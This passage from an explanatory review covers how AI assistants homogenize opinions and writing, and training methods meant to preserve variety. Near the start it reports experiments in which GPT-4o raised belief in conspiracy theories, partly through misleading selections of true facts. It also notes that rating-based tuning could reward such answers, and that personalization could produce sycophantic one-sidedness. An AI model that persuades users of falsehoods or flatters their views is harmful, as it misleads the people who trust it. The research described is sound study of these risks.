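- Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.9 points more than in a control group, and by 13.8 points more when people thought they were talking to a human.
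- Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control groups, even though little was yet known about the Trump attack.
- Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans who had endorsed such claims about the 2020 election.

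Few people would want to preserve these beliefs for the sake of variety. But the researchers had told the models to argue against them, so the experiments show that an assistant can have this effect, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

The same method can spread falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 people, in which models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase shrank to 4.6 points, while the reduction was still 11.0. Some of the remaining increase came from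 a misleading selection of true facts.

Preference tuning relies on people's ratings, which may be a poor guide to which of these models is better. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments more highly when the model promoted the theory. In the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, ratings were higher for debunking, so the evidence conflicts. However, a developer who trained a model only on ratings like those from the first two experiments would reward the misleading answers.

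### Shared language and new writers

A uniform style can also let more people take part in public debate. Someone who writes hesitantly, or in a dialect that readers look down on, may have good ideas that few people take seriously. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that a standard language can reduce this kind of bias. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers who had done worst on a creativity test gained the most from AI ideas. If AI assistance brings in people who would otherwise stay silent, public debate could include a wider range of experience even as the writing becomes more alike. Most studies of similarity would miss this benefit because they compare people who would all have written something anyway.

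Long before AI, printers, dictionaries and schools made spelling and grammar more uniform, and people used the common language to publish fierce disagreements about religion and politics. Sourati and colleagues reply that books and schools left people to absorb an idea and adapt it to what they already knew, whereas a language model can supply the finished argument. That difference applies to someone who submits a chatbot's essay unread, but much less to someone who asks it to correct a draft.

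### Whether anyone can still find a mistake

A shared error does less harm if people can discover it. Suppose 1,000 people look into a question, and each line of inquiry has a 1 percent chance of exposing a common mistake. If everyone inquires independently, somebody is almost certain to find it. If they all rely on the same ten sources, the chance that anyone finds it drops to about 10 percent. A society therefore needs some people who keep checking by other means and whom others will listen to, even if not everyone disagrees.

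Participants in Costello and colleagues' study changed their minds readily when they learned of a mistake. After GPT-4o without safeguards had persuaded them of a conspiracy theory, another conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in it fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers knew which claims were false, told participants that the model had misled them, and corrected the claims at once. Outside an experiment, someone has to notice the error first, and that is harder if the people who might notice it use the same assistant.

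When hundreds of millions of people use the same model, a developer that learns of an error can correct the answers they receive with a single update, whereas a false story in thousands of books and websites may circulate for decades. Whether convergence makes errors last longer therefore depends on how well outsiders can examine a model's answers and how willing its developer is to change them.

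### Questions without a right answer

The formula for shared error and Condorcet's theorem apply only to questions that have a correct answer, not to how much a driver's convenience should count against a pedestrian's safety or whether a story should end happily. If people converge on questions like these, they may find it easier to live together and compromise. But their votes and purchases are then a poorer guide to what would suit each of them, and people with unusual tastes may find that nobody caters to them.

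How people come to agree matters more on these questions, because nobody can check the result against the facts. In the deliberative polls in *DeliberationBench*, people's views moved closer together after they heard their opponents' reasons, which many would consider a legitimate way to change one's mind. Chatbots' moderate leanings could bring people to the same middle position without them meeting anyone who disagreed. A moderate position also favours people who are content with something close to current policy, so it isn't neutral.

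Most political disputes mix facts with values. Whether a congestion charge would reduce traffic is a factual question, and people who converge on a well-supported answer to it can still disagree about whether the reduction is worth the cost to drivers. An assistant that narrowed only the factual dispute would give a society most of the benefits of agreement with little loss. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives no sign that current models are this selective, because AI advice drew people together about as much on matters of taste and value as on tasks with a right answer.

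## Training methods meant to preserve variety

Developers can make a model's answers more varied by changing the training objective, the training data or the way they sample answers. Published methods of each kind recover a good deal of variety but usually reduce quality somewhat. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on models' answers, so their effect on users' writing and opinions is much less clear.

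### A separate weight for variety

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues proposed, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its answers widely, gets a new weight, α. Cross-entropy, which is high when the starting model would have found those answers improbable, keeps the weight β. The method maximizes

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

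If α equals β, this is standard RLHF. When a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the optimum is

odds of A after tuning = (odds of A before tuning)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

With a larger α, training therefore amplifies the majority less, and the starting model has less influence. The table continues the example in which 60 percent of raters prefer A, with β fixed at 0.1.

| α | A's share if the starting model gives A half the time | A's share if it gives A 10% of the time |
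|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard RLHF) | 98% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |

At α = 1, the model comes close to the raters' 60 percent from either starting point. Standard RLHF would need a different β for each.

However, a larger α also shrinks the difference in probability between good and bad answers. Suppose a tuned model is 1,000 times as likely to give one good answer as to give each of 100 poor ones. The poor answers then make up 9 percent of its output. Doubling α reduces the ratio from 1,000 to about 32, and the poor answers make up 76 percent. Real models can give many good answers, so the loss of quality is usually milder. Even so, Slocum and colleagues got their best results from an α between standard tuning and full proportionality.

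Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at higher sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied text, but it flattens the probabilities for each token separately, which soon produces nonsense words. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers. It gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature did on all nine combinations of three quality and three variety measures. It also did better on six of the nine than more refined sampling rules, which exclude improbable tokens.

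The extra variety also helped with difficult mathematics. Given 128 attempts at each of the hardest school problems, the more varied model outperformed one trained with standard DPO by 10 percent. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since a model that usually uses the right method gains nothing from trying others.

A developer could also choose how often each view should appear. Stance-distribution matching, a method from Dierking and colleagues, penalizes the model during training for departing from that mix. They proved that, at the optimum, the penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the model favors the better ones as strongly as it would without the penalty, so this method avoids the flattening that lowers quality somewhat in Soft Preference Learning.

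In a preliminary test on a small Llama model, researchers rewarded one end of a cultural value while bringing the mix of views on another value closer to its target. However, the practical version of the method pools the model's answers to all the relevant questions, so a model that always sided with drivers on parking and with pedestrians on speed limits could meet a half-and-half target. Everyone who asked about parking would still get the same view, so meeting the target would do little to stop users from converging on each question.

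### Rare good answers and human examples

Developers often build preference pairs by having a model write many answers and matching the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed only how the pairs are chosen. Their method takes one group of answers with scores near the top and another with scores near the bottom, then pairs the rarest answer in the top group with the most common one in the bottom group. The model is then trained on these pairs with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses uncommon words, or if an AI judge rates it as rare.

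The largest gain came from a task in which Llama 3.1 8B made up people's first names, birthplaces and jobs. Before training, the model used the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people with each version of the model and divided the number of different names, cities and jobs by the number of valid outputs. The average across the three was 24 percent before training, 9 percent after DPO and 54 percent after the new method, with almost no change in quality. The paper's headline gain of 45.6 percent is the difference between the last two figures in percentage points.

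This was an easy case because every correctly formatted description of a person earned the full reward, so variety didn't lower it. On a second task, listing five words for a story with a given title, the model's lists were 74.6 percent more varied than a DPO model's but scored 6.4 percent lower for quality. When the researchers turned such lists into full stories, the gain in distinct words shrank to 15 percent. Even that may overstate how varied the stories were, because Olmo 3 Think used more varied phrases than its base model but told more similar stories. The original Llama assistant wrote all the stories from the lists, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained this way would write a story by itself.

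Developers can instead train a model on what many different people said. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four small models on real answers to three opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical chance that two of a model's answers matched was within 10 percent of the human figure for every model and survey. Small datasets could make a model more repetitive. The one model that had started near the human level became more than twice as repetitive as people on one survey before it recovered.

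A model can match a group's variety and still get its opinions wrong. If 70 percent of a group says yes and a model says yes 30 percent of the time, two answers from the group match as often as two from the model. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the chance of a match can't differ between the humans and the model by more than the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the difference to 10 percentage points.

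*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings and poems. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs, often from one person. To predict the first output well, the model has to spread its probability over all the plausible outputs. Each further output gives more evidence of whose answers these are, which the model can use to adjust its predictions.

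The resulting models assigned higher probability to people's actual answers than the base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks from sources left out of training. Their best guesses improved less, with three significant gains and two losses. Ordinary assistants were worse than their own base models at this kind of adjustment, with significantly lower accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher accuracy in only seven.

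Spectrum Tuning does not teach a model to hold a conversation, so a developer would have to combine it with the training that makes an assistant useful. A model trained to imitate people can also reproduce their faults. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on human replies to personal problems, it regained the human range of tones, but experienced advisers liked its advice less.

### Asking for several answers at once

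Users can get more variety from a finished assistant without retraining it. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their account of typicality bias, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as "five jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, but with this prompt it gives a typical set of jokes, which should be closer to the range in its original training text.

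In one of the researchers' examples, a model continued a story that opened with "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, it wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about the last star in the universe going out, an email from a friend who has moved to Patagonia, and a disc jockey who collapses mid-song.

The method raised embedding-based variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also noticed the difference, but part of it came from asking for five answers at once. The table gives their ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

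| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers at once | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities made little difference for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise concludes that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. In its test on simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o scored 93 percent for coverage when asked only for 100 answers and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92 and 94 percent. Anyone who wants more varied ideas can therefore get much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling by asking for a list.

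The basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. More complex versions, in which the model reasons first or adds answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Verbalized Sampling on versions of Tülu 3 70B from successive stages of training. When the model was asked directly for a poem, variety fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. SFT again removed more variety than preference tuning did, but DPO nearly halved what was left. With Verbalized Sampling, variety was still about 30 percent after DPO, or two-thirds of the base model's level. The tuned model must therefore still be able to produce much of the variety that is lost with a direct request.

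### Letting a base model choose some of the words

A developer who still has the base model can use it to add variety. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combined a base model with its tuned version word by word. In their best version, the tuned model supplies punctuation and formatting. The base model supplies other words when its prediction is uncertain, which suggests that several continuations are plausible, and the tuned model supplies the rest. Adjusting how uncertain the prediction must be gives more variety or more polish.

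Out of ten answers to the same request, the Llama 3 8B base model gave about eight different ones and the tuned model fewer than three, but a reward model scored the tuned model's answers far higher (7.62 against 1.28). Combining the two models did 21.3 percent better than the strongest alternative that needed no training, across many measures of variety and quality. Four expert annotators judged the combination's sets of answers more varied than the tuned model's in 79 percent of comparisons on one group of requests and 64 percent on another. They also rated the combination's answers higher for quality, although the reward model gave the two almost the same scores.

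The base model contributed most at the beginning of an answer, where a writer might name a character or pick a subject. This may be why the method works without spoiling the rest of the answer. In Li and colleagues' story experiment, stories also kept much of their variety when people supplied only the plan and a model wrote the rest. Combining two tuned Llama models in the same way brought almost no benefit, which supports the view that a second assistant helps only if its range of answers is narrow in a different way.

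When the method is set to favour variety, answers sometimes stop too early. The base model has no safety training, so Wang and colleagues recommend ordinary content filters. Only the leading companies could offer the method to users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because they don't release their base models.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had models reason in several languages and pooled the answers, which covered a broader range of cultural knowledge and values. *PRISM* (2026) proposes a training method that lets people steer a model to produce variety on demand, which it notes existing methods rarely allow. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond to special tokens that each select a different mode of answering. If a developer assigned such modes to users at random, people who sent the same request would be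 less likely to get the same answer.

### Stories that still follow the same arc

These gains may be shallower than they look, because most of the tests measure variety by counting distinct words or comparing embeddings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines two deeper features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. The variety of both still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve it. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward signal.

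A method like Diverse Preference Optimization could vary the wording of stories without varying their plots. Suppose the reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories that move from loss to hope. Most of the top-scoring stories will then have that arc, so the one chosen for its rare words will usually have it too. The model being trained learns to tell the same kind of story with more unusual names and settings. Readers might well notice the shared arc before they notice the varied vocabulary.

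Drawing on the base model could avoid part of this problem, because the base model has never been trained on the reward. Wang and colleagues did measure plots. At comparable quality, stories from their combined model varied more in turning points and emotional intensity than stories from the tuned model. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same stories.

### Whose views a model should represent

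A model can give varied answers and still leave out many people's views, since random variation isn't tied to what people believe. Some researchers have therefore changed how training represents the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A developer can then distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half hate, but must still decide which the model should give.

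MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed in 2024, makes that decision by aiming for the best result for the least satisfied group. In the earlier example of three replies about city traffic, six raters liked a ban best and a charge second, while the other four liked the charge best and the ban least. Suppose raters get 2 points for their first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their last. Always recommending the charge gives the larger group 1 point. Recommending the ban a third of the time and the charge otherwise gives both groups an average of 1.33, the highest possible for the worse-off group. The result would be the same if the groups were nine and one instead of six and four.

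Fairness produces variety in this example, but it doesn't always. If a fourth reply explained all three policies and was worth 1.5 points to everyone, the same rule would favour giving that reply every time.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims a developer might have. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable opinion, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint the user or developer specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

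These aims would affect users differently. In the earlier example, opinions had a standard deviation of 2 and everyone moved halfway towards the assistant's answer. The table shows the result of the same shift under each aim, assuming that a steerable model takes the user's own view.

| Aim | What a user receives | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The range of reasonable views | Between 1 and 2 |
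| Steerable | The user's own viewpoint | 2 |
| Distributional | One view, drawn at random from the population's | 1.4 |

The Overton result depends on how readers use the range of views. Their differences survive if each reader moves towards the nearest view on the list, but if they all take the middle of the range as the answer, they converge as much as they would with a single narrow answer. Matching a population's distribution would still bring people closer together, although it sounds like the most direct way to fix a narrow model.

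Each aim has its own difficulty. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Applying that test loosely gives false balance to weak claims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the people who judge which views are reasonable determine whose range of opinion a benchmark measures. A steerable model needs limits on which viewpoints it will adopt, and it may reduce a broad group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats common but harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it isn't obvious which population an assistant used worldwide should match.

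The first aim, presenting several views in an answer, fits current practice best. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that this aim is compatible with ordinary alignment training because longer answers usually include a few perspectives already. An earlier system used models adapted to different communities to generate views and another model to summarize those views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views by itself.

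### Personalization and the user's own side

Personalization is a form of steering in which the viewpoint comes from the user's own history. The developer trains a reward model that accounts for who is asking, often using only a few of that person's past choices, and the assistant then favours answers that person is likely to prefer. This removes the problem of pooling, in which the majority's preferences outweigh a minority's.

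Personalization also removes the safeguard that opposing preferences cancel out when users' data are pooled. Suppose half of all users support a car ban and half oppose it, and each user prefers an answer from their own side 80 percent of the time. Training on the pooled data doesn't push the model towards either side, but a personalized reward model learns each user's 80 percent preference. At β = 0.1, the usual amplification turns those odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to one, so each user practically never sees the other side's case unless they ask for it.

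Such an assistant would leave its users as varied as it found them, but the variety would be less useful to them because they would not have to test their opinions, and mistaken beliefs would be as protected from challenge as sound ones.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that the danger is limited with current models, since even their more sycophantic adviser didn't drive people apart. The risk also depends on what the developer personalizes. A vegan benefits if an assistant stops suggesting recipes with cheese, to adapt an example from Dierking and colleagues, and loses nothing if it remembers a preference for short answers. A developer could have the assistant learn these preferences from each user but treat facts and political arguments the same way for everyone.

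### What developers say they want

In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which it has since revised, OpenAI told its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions on a contested question fairly. They were also generally to present arguments from any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asked. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic reasoned that a model talking with so many people could have an outsized influence if it nudged them towards its own views, and it listed the homogenization of views among the results it wanted Claude to help avoid.

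In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, both companies want an Overton-pluralistic default that users can steer. Neither company's policy requires its models to match the distribution of opinion in any population. A model could follow either policy perfectly and still give everyone who asks about a subject much the same balanced overview. Training may also fall short of the policy, as it did for the models whose positions shifted when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed a single loaded term.

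### From varied answers to varied users

None of the papers on Soft Preference Learning, Diverse Preference Optimization, survey fine-tuning, Verbalized Sampling or combined models reports an experiment in which people used the more varied model to write their own texts or form opinions. People judged finished outputs in the tests of Verbalized Sampling and of combined models, but this shows only that readers can see the difference.

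Padmakumar and He's essay experiment suggests how much these methods could achieve, because one group wrote with GPT-3, a base model, and another with InstructGPT, a preference-tuned model. On each of the four measures of similarity, any increase with GPT-3 was at most a third as large as the increase with InstructGPT. A method that restored all of a base model's variety might therefore remove most of the convergence in that kind of writing. This estimate is rough because the two models differed in more than their tuning and the differences between the groups were small.

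Users can undo some of the benefit through their choices. If an assistant offers five varied ideas and most people pick the most familiar one, the typicality bias that narrowed the model also narrows the set of ideas people use. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers who could request five ideas converged almost as much as those who could request one, although every idea came from the same fixed prompt.

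Röttger and colleagues came closest to a test on users' own opinions when they used reward models to reduce exaggeration, but this also made the AI paragraphs less popular with writers. A developer that trains on its users' choices would tend to undo such a correction, so it would last only if the developer kept it despite the lower ratings.
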